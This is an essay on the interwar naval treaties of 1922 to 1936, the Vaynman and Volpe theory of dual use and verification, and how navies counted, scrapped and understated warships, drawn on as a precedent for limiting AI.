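# Convertible ships, aircraft and civil-military dual use in interwar naval arms limitation, compared with AI

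## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the meaning of dual use

Between 1922 and 1936 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies by treaty. They scrapped battleships, some still under construction, accepted ceilings on fleet tonnage, and for most of the period built very few large warships. Tadashi Nakatani, writing for 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, calls the 1922 agreement the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on the capital ships of great powers.

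The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 are an obvious precedent for anyone who hopes that governments might agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI). A common reply is that the precedent does not apply because warships had no civilian counterpart and AI does. Testing that reply requires some knowledge of the ships, the rules and the dates, and a more precise definition of "dual use".

### Ships and tons

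A battleship carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour afloat and was built to fight other battleships. A battlecruiser had guns of similar size but gave up armour for speed. A cruiser was a smaller, long-ranged warship that scouted for the fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. An aircraft carrier had a flat deck on which aeroplanes could take off and land. An auxiliary was a naval ship that supported the fleet but was not built to fight, such as a tanker, a repair ship or a troop transport. A liner was a large merchant ship that carried passengers on a fixed route and timetable.

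The treaties measured these ships by weight. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with the amount of fuel on board. Before 1922, each navy calculated displacement in its own way. *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, introduced a common measure called standard displacement. This was the weight of the ship complete and ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition, provisions and stores, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare fresh water for its boilers). It was given in tons of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. Because fuel was excluded, the oil that ships carried for long ocean voyages did not count towards a navy's treaty tonnage. Ships already completed kept their old national ratings, so the figures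 for the fleets of 1922 mix different measures.

The treaty also used standard displacement to separate types of ship. It defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches. Battleships and battlecruisers were both well above these thresholds.

### The building race and the Washington Conference

In 1916 the US Congress funded a three-year naval programme centred on ten battleships and six battlecruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and he continued the programme after the armistice of 1918. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he argued that a United States outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself for renewed rivalry among the great powers.

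Japan's navy answered with a plan for eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and the navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, admitted that the country could not keep up the pace. Britain came out of the war with the world's strongest fleet, but many of its ships were ageing. It had begun spending on four new capital ships, even though its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, hated the idea of American supremacy at sea but feared a contest with a richer country even more. Nakatani reckons that Britain could have hoped for no better than third place if the race had continued.

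The United States could best afford to continue building warships, but Congress had lost patience with the expense. Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed a conference with Britain and Japan to cut naval spending, Congress backed the resolution by a large majority, and President Warren Harding, who had campaigned for a big navy, sent out the invitations. Nine countries met in Washington from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. Some of the talks concerned China and the Pacific. The three largest naval powers made most of the important naval decisions.

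Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference with a detailed offer instead of the speech of welcome the delegates had expected. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on fifteen unfinished capital ships, some of them over 80 per cent complete, and Hughes proposed to scrap them all if the other powers made comparable sacrifices. The plan, set out ship by ship in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), also called for a ten-year halt to building new capital ships. According to The Spectator (1921), the British, American and Japanese navies would abandon or scrap 66 ships in total, leaving Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

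The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. Japanese planners believed that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same conclusion and therefore insisted on 60. Katō accepted 60 per cent in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, which would make it harder for an American or British fleet to operate near Japan. Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he did not expect Congress to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. The treaty also set lower limits for France and Italy, partly because Britain did not want to be the only European power under a limit.

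The five powers signed on 6 February 1922. Their totals, in tons of standard displacement, were these:

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship figures were ceilings for each fleet as new ships gradually replaced old ones. At first, Britain could keep ships rated at 580,450 tons and Japan ships rated at 301,320. The ceilings were slightly above Hughes's first offer of 500,000 tons for Britain and 300,000 for Japan. They were raised after Japan kept the new battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had marked for scrapping, and the United States and Britain each won the right to two more modern ships in return.

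The Washington treaty limited individual ships as well as total tonnage. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Carriers were normally limited to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two larger ones and use condemned capital ships to do it. Another article restricted what governments could do in peacetime to prepare merchant ships for war. The total carrier allowance was generous given how few carriers existed. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, point out that the powers had nearly filled their battleship tonnage but used little of their carrier tonnage, which gave them a reason to build carriers.

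Smaller warships faced much looser limits. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could have any number of cruisers, destroyers (small, fast ships armed chiefly with torpedoes) and submarines. Britain had wanted to abolish the submarine. When the others refused, its delegates rejected any limit on cruiser numbers, according to the New Zealand delegate's report, now in the National Library of New Zealand.

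### The London treaties and the end of the limits

The Washington treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, the date of ratification recorded in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). It was to last until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for all five on that date by giving two years' notice. If none gave notice in time, the treaty would continue until two years after one did.

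Meanwhile, competition had moved to the ships without a total limit. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them. France and Italy stayed away, and the other three powers could not agree on how to divide light tonnage. A second attempt, in London, succeeded, and the same five powers signed a treaty on 22 April 1930. The treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also stopped the laying down of new capital ships until the end of 1936, except for some tonnage already due to France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to remove nine more old capital ships from their battle fleets.

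The central part of the 1930 treaty limited total tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. The cruiser limits were 323,500 tons for the United States, 339,000 for the Commonwealth and 208,850 for Japan. Japan did better in these classes than it had in 1922, with about 70 per cent of the American total in destroyers and equality in submarines, though still only 60 per cent in cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. The treaty also made two changes of definition that bear on conversion. It counted any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, and able to launch and land them, as a carrier regardless of size, whereas the 1922 treaty had counted only ships above 10,000 tons. It also created a class of exempt vessels, naval ships that did not count towards the tonnage limits if they stayed below set limits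 of size, speed and armament.

Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio, and from 1930 they challenged it openly. Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which none would do. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that nations with different defensive needs could have equal security without equal fleets. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, added that the treaty would bind Japan and the other signatories for two more years.

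Japan took part in a second London conference but walked out on 15 January 1936, which the U.S. Naval Institute treats as the beginning of the end for naval limitation. On 25 March the United States, France and the British Empire signed a treaty without Japan or Italy. The treaty, reprinted as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, set no limits on total tonnage. It capped the size of individual ships (35,000 tons for a capital ship, 23,000 for a carrier, 8,000 for most new cruisers) and otherwise relied on openness. Each government had to announce its building programme every year and give particulars of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. It also had to give the same notice before converting a completed ship into a carrier, a cruiser or another of the main combatant types.

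The 1936 treaty was to run to the end of 1942, but war ended it early. In 1938, after reports that Japan and Germany were building very large battleships, the signatories had relaxed its size limits (encyclopedia entry, *London Naval Treaties*). Britain suspended its obligations on 3 September 1939 (U.S. State Department, 1939). France followed on 10 September, in a note that Ambassador Bullitt passed to Washington (Bullitt, 1939, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*), and the United States on 2 October, by a telegram from Secretary of State Hull (Hull, 1939, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

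The 1922 treaty and all the tonnage limits of 1930 lapsed together on 31 December 1936, the most important date for the history of conversion. Until then Japan had to keep its carriers within a national allowance of 81,000 tons. The allowance at first covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, but the 1930 treaty extended it to carriers of any size. From 1 January 1937 no treaty limited the number or size of Japan's warships, so a Japanese yard that turned a liner into a carrier in 1941 broke no naval treaty. It is harder to establish whether the liner's designers had planned for that use while the limits were still in force.

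### Four meanings of dual use

A technology is dual-use when it has both military and civilian applications. That definition covers several different situations, which are easy to confuse in arguments about arms control.

Sometimes the same object serves both civil and military uses without modification. A tanker can carry fuel to a fleet one month and to a city the next. Hughes's proposal exempted fuel ships, supply ships and tugs from its limits. An AI model that can summarise both an insurer's files and an army's intelligence reports is dual-use in this sense.

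In other cases the object needs conversion, meaning it must be rebuilt or refitted before it can change roles. How much a rival should worry then depends on the cost and time required. A liner that can take guns in a few weeks is a more immediate threat than one that must spend a year in dock. The American negotiators of 1921 recognized this. They exempted "vessels readily convertible from merchant vessels", and they proposed no limit on naval aircraft because commercial types were so easy to adapt. Their document ended by observing that merchant fleets would matter more as navies shrank, so the powers would need rules on converting merchant ships for war.

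A factory can have dual use even when its products do not. The slipway, cranes and riveters that produce a passenger ship can also produce a cruiser, although the two ships are easy to tell apart. Such civilian plant, skills and equipment make up a country's latent capacity for military production. Hughes's draft touched on the danger that a state might use its factories to start work on a ship before the rules allowed it. The draft would have forbidden making hull sections, engines or guns for a new capital ship before the government had authorised the ship. The final treaty contained no such ban.

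Finally, civilian and military uses may rely on the same knowledge. Designers of warships and merchant ships both drew on what was known about hulls, turbines and steel, much as the methods for training a commercial AI model also work for a military one. Treaties can do least about this kind of dual use, because governments can count ships and inspect yards but cannot remove engineers' knowledge.

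The claim under test is that the powers could limit warships because warships had no civilian counterpart, and that AI, which has one, will be hard to limit in the same way. How true the first half is depends on what "counterpart" means. If it means a similar finished object, the claim is right about battleships, since no shipping company ran one and nobody could have made one out of a liner. It is much less secure for carriers and for cruisers used against merchant shipping, because civilian ships could plausibly be converted for those roles. If "counterpart" also covers shipyards and engineering knowledge, the claim is wrong, because these had civilian uses everywhere. The word should mean the same thing for AI, because comparing only the finished ships with AI's products, factories and knowledge will show a contrast whatever the facts are.

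## Distinguishability and integration: a theory of when dual use blocks arms control

Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart, yet governments have limited many weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that whether dual use prevents an agreement depends on how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how much else a foreign inspector would learn while checking.

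### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

The theory builds on Vaynman's earlier work with Andrew Coe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they asked why states pay for arms races when they could agree to keep their arms at current levels and save the money. They thought the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, was incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. With enough access, inspectors would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

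Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out, what else is kept there and how best to attack it. A rival might then gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman worked this out as a bargaining game between two states, one of which may arm while the other watches. In each round the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. A deal that relies only on the watching state's own spies and other intelligence is possible when

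δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the two sides' combined gain from the deal compared with its collapse. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had its new weapons, V is what it would get if caught and punished, and δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from it, less the cost. The left-hand side is the most the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance that the arming becomes known. A close civilian counterpart undermines the deal through τ, because it makes cheating harder to recognise.

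A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but above a certain level of openness, the rival would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that, no agreement will work, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other. Without this trade-off, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

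Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who searched its buildings and the presidential palaces would have learned how to target him. Iraq obstructed those visits even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

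In 1932 the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, warned that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. It saw no need for inspectors to check the number of ships or the size of their guns, because other governments already knew both. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the powers could limit large warships because they could watch one another's shipbuilding without inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections that Britain was unwilling to accept.

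### The two measures

Coe and Vaynman treated dual use as one of several things that could make cheating hard to detect. Vaynman and Volpe split dual use into two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form or use from its civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much harm monitoring can do.

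They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and materials, whereas some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathways.** Military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or from separate ones that make it costly to switch.
- **Deployment patterns.** A missile in an underground silo at an isolated range looks nothing like a space rocket on an open launch pad, even if the two share much of their technology.
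- **Conversion speed.** The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time rivals have to notice.

These attributes can conflict, since a civilian machine might look quite different from a weapon but still convert quickly into one. In such cases, Vaynman and Volpe decide which attribute matters most.

Integration depends on a technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, the cost of producing and fielding one more unit. Cheap technologies spread further. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because a technology can be widely used in one sector but not the other. Armies use artillery in many kinds of operation, but its civilian uses are limited to jobs such as setting off avalanches. Chemical weapons have a specialised military role, while related chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy.

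Wide use makes inspection riskier. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. An inspector who examines one may find weaknesses that other drones share, and may also see unrelated weapons stored beside it. A visit to a civilian drone factory would reveal part of the country's latent military capacity and might give away trade secrets.

### Four zones and an example of each

Each measure can be high or low, which gives four combinations, and Vaynman and Volpe propose a hypothesis for each. The last column shows how many historical episodes they assign to each combination.

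| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Permissive zone | High | Low | Few obstacles from dual use | 2 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Agreements possible with little or no inspection | 16 |
| Dead zone | Low | High | Hardly any workable agreements | 5 |

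Long-range rockets entered the permissive zone around 1970. They had always been expensive and had few uses, so their integration was low. But in 1962, American intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. When the two governments discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

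Coe and Vaynman had credited the same breakthrough to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate focused on visible differences between the rockets and had little to do with improved satellites. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a difference visible from orbit helps only a government that has satellites to see it.

Nuclear technology is the theory's main example of the detection constraint. An enrichment plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and a weapons programme can look like a civilian one until its final stage. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or ships. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could therefore rely on intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. West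 German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not object on wider military grounds.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 illustrate the disclosure constraint. Ships had so many uses that an inspector in a shipyard could have learned about vessels that no treaty covered. The powers avoided this problem by leaving inspection out of the treaties. According to Vaynman and Volpe, they could do without it because ordinary intelligence services could recognise a warship by its heavy guns, armour and powerful engines.

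In the dead zone, states need inspection but consider its security risks too great. Vaynman and Volpe's longest example is anti-satellite weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. By then, satellites also supported armies in the field and industries such as shipping. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures involved in inspection could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. The one agreement in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

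### The technologies tested

To test the hypotheses, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a weapon platform (a vehicle or delivery system that carries weapons). They drew on existing lists of military innovations and sensitive technologies, then checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies. The scores of five, including rockets, changed over time, so they split each of these into two periods, for a total of 29 episodes.

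Vaynman and Volpe publish their coding rules and case studies in an online appendix. For each technology, they set a definition and a starting date, describe its attributes, and assign high or low scores by judgement, without a formula. They then examine whether governments signed, rejected or never discussed limits, what monitoring any agreement contained, and whether negotiators worried about detection or disclosure. Finally, they grade how well the episode fits the hypothesis for its zone.

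They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one (biological weapons since 1953) as moderate support, five as neutral, and none as evidence against it. Three of the neutral episodes concern airships, railcars and torpedoes. Victorious powers restricted these in defeated countries, so the effect of the technology is hard to isolate. In the other two, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons for not wanting limits.

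The list omits anything that cannot serve as a weapon or platform in its own right: components, technologies that merely improve other weapons, transport and support, and the means of production. It therefore excludes semiconductors, which are components, and high-performance computers, which are means of production. In a quick trial coding, Vaynman and Volpe scored both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. They left both out partly because their subject is arms, and partly because including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is. States have never seriously tried to limit such things and would have gained little from doing so, which means the absence of treaties is not evidence that dual use prevented them.

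This was a sensible precaution, but it means the data include no direct test of limits on chips or shipyards. The appendix does have one example of how difficult limits on factories can be. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate general machinery from machinery for making arms, when many of some 7,000 factories could produce both military and civilian goods. One firm, Rheinmetall, used railway work as cover for making artillery.

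Vaynman and Volpe nonetheless forecast that military AI will fall into the dead zone. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at a Canadian university, is less categorical about the hardware. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he places the large computing clusters that train AI models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are conspicuous industrial installations but the same cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work.

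### How ships and aircraft score

Vaynman and Volpe treat ships as a single episode from 1869 to 2020, and rate them as highly distinguishable throughout and highly integrated in both military and civilian life. The episode begins with HMS Devastation, a British warship without masts that carried its main guns in turrets. It covers nearly every type of metal-hulled vessel, including battleships, aircraft carriers, liners and tankers, but not submarines, which have their own entry.

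The distinguishability score rests on three differences between warships and civilian ships. Warships have guns or missiles, armour and advanced engines, while civilian ships are slower and simpler. Naval yards build warships individually with costly materials and equipment, while commercial yards use simpler methods suited to mass production. The two kinds of ship also generally sail under different flags, appear in different registers and do different work. The integration score is high because merchant ships carry goods and passengers, catch fish and support research, and warships do everything from coastal patrol to long-range air strikes.

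Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss conversion speed, the remaining attribute of distinguishability, in their reasons for the ship score. They acknowledge exceptions only in footnotes. In both world wars, navies used Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchant ships to lure submarines to the surface. The merchant aircraft carriers of the Second World War were modified tankers and grain ships that flew civilian flags and operated aircraft against submarines. More recently, China has used civilian ships for what appear to be military purposes. The entry also lists a 1907 international convention on converting merchant ships into warships, which suggests that governments already thought such conversions common enough to need rules.

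Fixed-wing aircraft receive the same scores for a single episode from 1903 to 2020. Vaynman and Volpe argue that combat aircraft have no civilian equivalent and that military and civilian aircraft overlap mainly in transport. During the First World War, designers began to build aircraft around their weapons, with an emphasis on power and agility. Airlines in the 1920s wanted larger aircraft that could carry more and fly further. In the 1930s, civilian operators prioritised comfort, safety and economy over the speed and manoeuvrability that air forces wanted, although both adopted improvements such as retractable landing gear.

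Vaynman and Volpe admit exceptions here too. Several military aircraft share the basic airframe of the Boeing 737 airliner, though heavily modified, and air forces have armed light civilian aeroplanes to fight insurgents. In the Second World War, the United States converted civilian industries to mass-produce military aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe treat this as short-lived, because aircraft later became too complex for such a quick conversion.

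The high score for aircraft fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's account of the interwar years, in which the powers failed to limit air forces because civil and military aviation were hard to tell apart. Most of the agreements that support the later coding date from after 1945, including the Korean armistice of 1953 and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. A single score for 1903 to 2020 may therefore suit jet fighters better than the aeroplanes of 1932.

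### Weaknesses in the method

Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory, defined the categories, assigned the scores and judged the results themselves. They published their case studies, so readers can check their judgements, and some of these look fragile. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores in the summary table: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place chemical weapons under the detection constraint, where inspections should be possible, and biological weapons in the dead zone. Both placements match what happened, since the chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one does not, but the scores alone could not have predicted the difference.

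The hypotheses are also easier to confirm than the tally of 23 suggests. Under the detection constraint, both the nuclear treaty, where states accepted inspections, and the failed missile freeze, where they did not, count as strong support. Vaynman and Volpe can defend this because they are predicting which obstacles negotiators will face, not only whether negotiations succeed. But a theory that fits both results is hard to refute by counting treaties. Motor vehicles are another doubtful success for the theory. The summary table records no agreements on them and no attempt at one, and Vaynman and Volpe excluded semiconductors for much the same reason.

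A technology's distinguishability score can depend on how its category is defined. Vaynman and Volpe rate motor vehicles as indistinguishable because combatants can bolt a heavy gun to an ordinary pickup truck, but they put armoured vehicles in a separate category, which they rate as highly distinguishable. They do not similarly separate armed merchant ships from purpose-built warships. If they had, the merchant ships might well have scored low on distinguishability.

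Vaynman and Volpe accept that the balance of power and domestic politics affect arms control, but they hold these and other causes constant to isolate the effect of technology. Daley points out that the talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention also broke down over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. In her later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and traces many of them to political upheaval. When a country's politics become unsettled, its rivals grow less sure of how it will behave. Hostile states may risk an agreement they would once have dismissed, provided it comes with strong monitoring, while states on better terms may put informal restraint into writing.

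This is a serious gap for the naval treaties. Ships have the same scores in 1912, when Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships, in 1922, when five powers agreed to scrap them, and in 1937, when the tonnage limits had ended. Constant scores cannot explain these changes, so the explanation has to come from cost, the impatience of Congress and Japan's resentment of its ratio. Distinguishability can explain only how governments that wanted limits managed without inspectors.

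## Countability: why battleships could be listed, measured and scrapped

An observer who can tell a battleship from a freighter still has to find out how many battleships there are. How hard that is depends on countability, meaning whether the things being limited come in few, large, separate units that governments can list, measure and destroy. Naval mines are easy to distinguish from civilian goods but hard to count because, like AI chips, they are small, numerous and easy to hide. Large liners were easy to count, since there were few of them and each had a name and a published timetable, but an outsider could not be sure which ones a navy meant to arm.

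Vaynman and Volpe do not score countability separately, but they rely on something close to it to explain how the naval treaties managed without inspectors. They argue that warships were hard to hide and took a long time to build, often in plain sight, so intelligence agencies could work out what a yard was building and check that it met the treaty limits. The evidence that agencies could work out what was being built is much stronger than the evidence that they could check it against the limits.

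### Seventy ships by name

The 1922 treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists every capital ship each power could keep and its tonnage, from Britain's Hood at 41,200 tons down to four Italian ships of 12,600. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every other capital ship they had built or begun. The only additions were two modern ships each for Britain and the United States, in return for letting Japan keep Mutsu.

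| Power | Ships named in 1922 | Ships of 35,000 tons that would fill the ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 18 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 9 |
| France | 10 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 49 |

Each tonnage ceiling was an exact multiple of 35,000 tons, the most a new capital ship was allowed to displace. The ceiling therefore also limited the number of ships a navy could have if it built them all to the maximum size.

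The treaty scheduled the change from the first column to the second year by year. The British timetable, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, used letters for ships that did not yet exist. In 1935, for example, Britain was to lay down ship J, complete E and F, and scrap Tiger, Queen Elizabeth, Warspite and Barham. By 1942 it was to have 15 ships. Italy's timetable, transcribed by ibiblio, was looser. Italy reserved the right to divide its tonnage as it liked, provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons, so it could have chosen more, smaller ships. In 1930 the three biggest navies agreed to speed up the reductions, which left them with 15, 15 and 9 capital ships, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog.

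A power could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and could lay the new keel after 17 years. With a few exceptions, no power could lay a new keel before 12 November 1931. If a ship sank by accident, its owner could replace it at once.

Other articles stopped governments from getting round the list. A government could not sell or give a warship to a foreign navy, build an oversized one for a foreign customer, or seize a foreign customer's unfinished ship in wartime. It also could not turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except for the two that each power could rebuild as carriers.

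The list fixed the number of ships more firmly than their strength. Countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but most could not alter a ship's side armour or the size, number or general mounting of its main guns. The treaty did not mention gun elevation, which affects range. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), Britain and the United States at first read the rule differently. In Goldstein and Maurer's essay collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), John Maurer describes British complaints that American modernisation broke the treaty. By the early 1930s many American officers thought their rebuilt battle fleet was better than Britain's, although the treaty gave the two countries equal tonnage.

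### What made a ship count as scrapped

Taking a ship off the list required physical work in two stages. In the first, the owner made it incapable of further warlike service by removing or destroying:

- all guns, and the revolving parts of the turrets
- the machinery that worked the gun mountings
- the range-finders and other instruments for aiming
- all ammunition, mines and torpedoes
- the wireless equipment
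- any platforms for aircraft
- either the side armour and the conning tower (the armoured post from which officers steered in battle) or the main engines

In the second stage, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. Breaking up meant removing the boilers, machinery and armour, and all deck, side and bottom plating. Each power could keep only one target ship at a time. For the ships condemned in 1922, the first stage had to be complete within six months of the treaty taking effect (February 1924) and the second within eighteen months (February 1925).

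These rules worked because a battleship's fighting value lay in a few heavy parts. A government could not secretly put back turrets or an armour belt, and a foreign officer could see from a passing boat whether they were there. The treaty relied on this when it allowed some disarmed hulls to stay afloat. Britain could keep two old battleships, Colossus and Collingwood, for non-combatant purposes once it had carried out the first stage of scrapping.

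### Monitoring without inspectors

The treaty created no inspectorate. Each government had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing, when it had authorised the replacements and when it had laid their keels. It also had to report each new ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and mean draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), and to report these figures again on completion. Oddly, the duty covered cruisers built for countries outside the treaty but not those a power built for itself.

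Battleships took years to build, so other governments had plenty of time to check a declared ship and to notice an undeclared one. The gap between the 17-year and 20-year rules implies the negotiators expected construction to take about three years, and Italy's timetable allowed four. According to Naval Gazing, no country began a battleship after entering a war and finished it in time to fight in that war.

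Battleships were also built in only a few yards, so there were few places to look for them. Every Japanese-built ship on the 1922 list came from one of four yards, at Kure, Yokosuka, Nagasaki and Kobe. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, feared that British yards would lose the ability to build large warships if they stood idle for ten years, which suggests that the work was specialised.

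Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies to report on the host country's navy, did much of the monitoring. The US Office of Naval Intelligence shrank from more than 300 people in 1918 to 42 by 1920, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. It had so little money for attachés that it often chose them more for private wealth than for qualifications. In Tokyo, attachés relied heavily on newspapers and Japanese naval journals. This small service was still adequate for monitoring battleships, which suggests that battleships were easy to count.

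### Cruisers heavier than their declared weight

Weight was much harder to check. Standard displacement described a ship ready for war but without fuel, a state that no real ship was ever in, according to Naval Gazing. An outsider had to work it out from the hull. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces, and a ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so

displacement in tons = length × beam × draught × *C* ÷ 35

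with the dimensions in feet. *C* is the share of a rectangular box of those dimensions that the hull fills.

Japan's Mogami-class cruisers, completed from 1935, show how a navy could exploit this. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A box with those dimensions would hold about 15,900 tons of seawater. A hull displacing 8,500 tons would fill 54 per cent of the box, which is plausible for a fast cruiser.

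The real ships displaced about 11,000 tons. An observer with a good photograph could estimate the length and beam, but most of the extra weight went into draught. At the declared dimensions, each additional foot of draught adds at least 575 tons, so an extra 2,500 tons would lower the hull by about four feet at most. The cruisers also carried 2,400 tons of oil, which did not count towards the limit. A foreign officer who saw one riding low in the water could not tell whether it was overweight or had just filled its tanks. Naval Gazing estimates, in a comment on the 2018 article, that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 per cent by reporting a false draught. The Mogami class exceeded its declared weight by almost exactly that much.

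Italy also understated the displacement of its cruisers. The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, but Gorizia, commissioned in 1931, had a standard displacement of 11,683 tons, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*.

| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mogami class (Japan) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |

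Italy had not accepted the 1930 limits on total cruiser tonnage, so its deception gained it only a better-protected ship. Japan had accepted them, so understating its cruisers' weight made room for two more. According to Navypedia, a warship reference site, Japan had 50,955 tons of cruiser allowance left to use by the end of 1936 and planned to divide it into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. At 11,000 tons each, the same allowance would have covered only four ships.

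Any new warship above 10,000 tons, other than a carrier, was by definition a capital ship, so the excess meant that both navies had, strictly, built capital ships that appeared on no list. In practice this mattered little, because an 11,000-ton cruiser was still far weaker than a battleship. The two types differed so much in size that errors of a thousand tons or so did not make the count unreliable.

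### What rival navies knew

Foreign experts could see that the Japanese figures were suspicious. The Mogamis carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and when British intelligence passed on their announced weight in 1935, the Royal Navy's director of naval construction replied, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying." Both explanations were partly right. The ships were heavier than announced, but they were also unstable, and firing trials cracked their welds.

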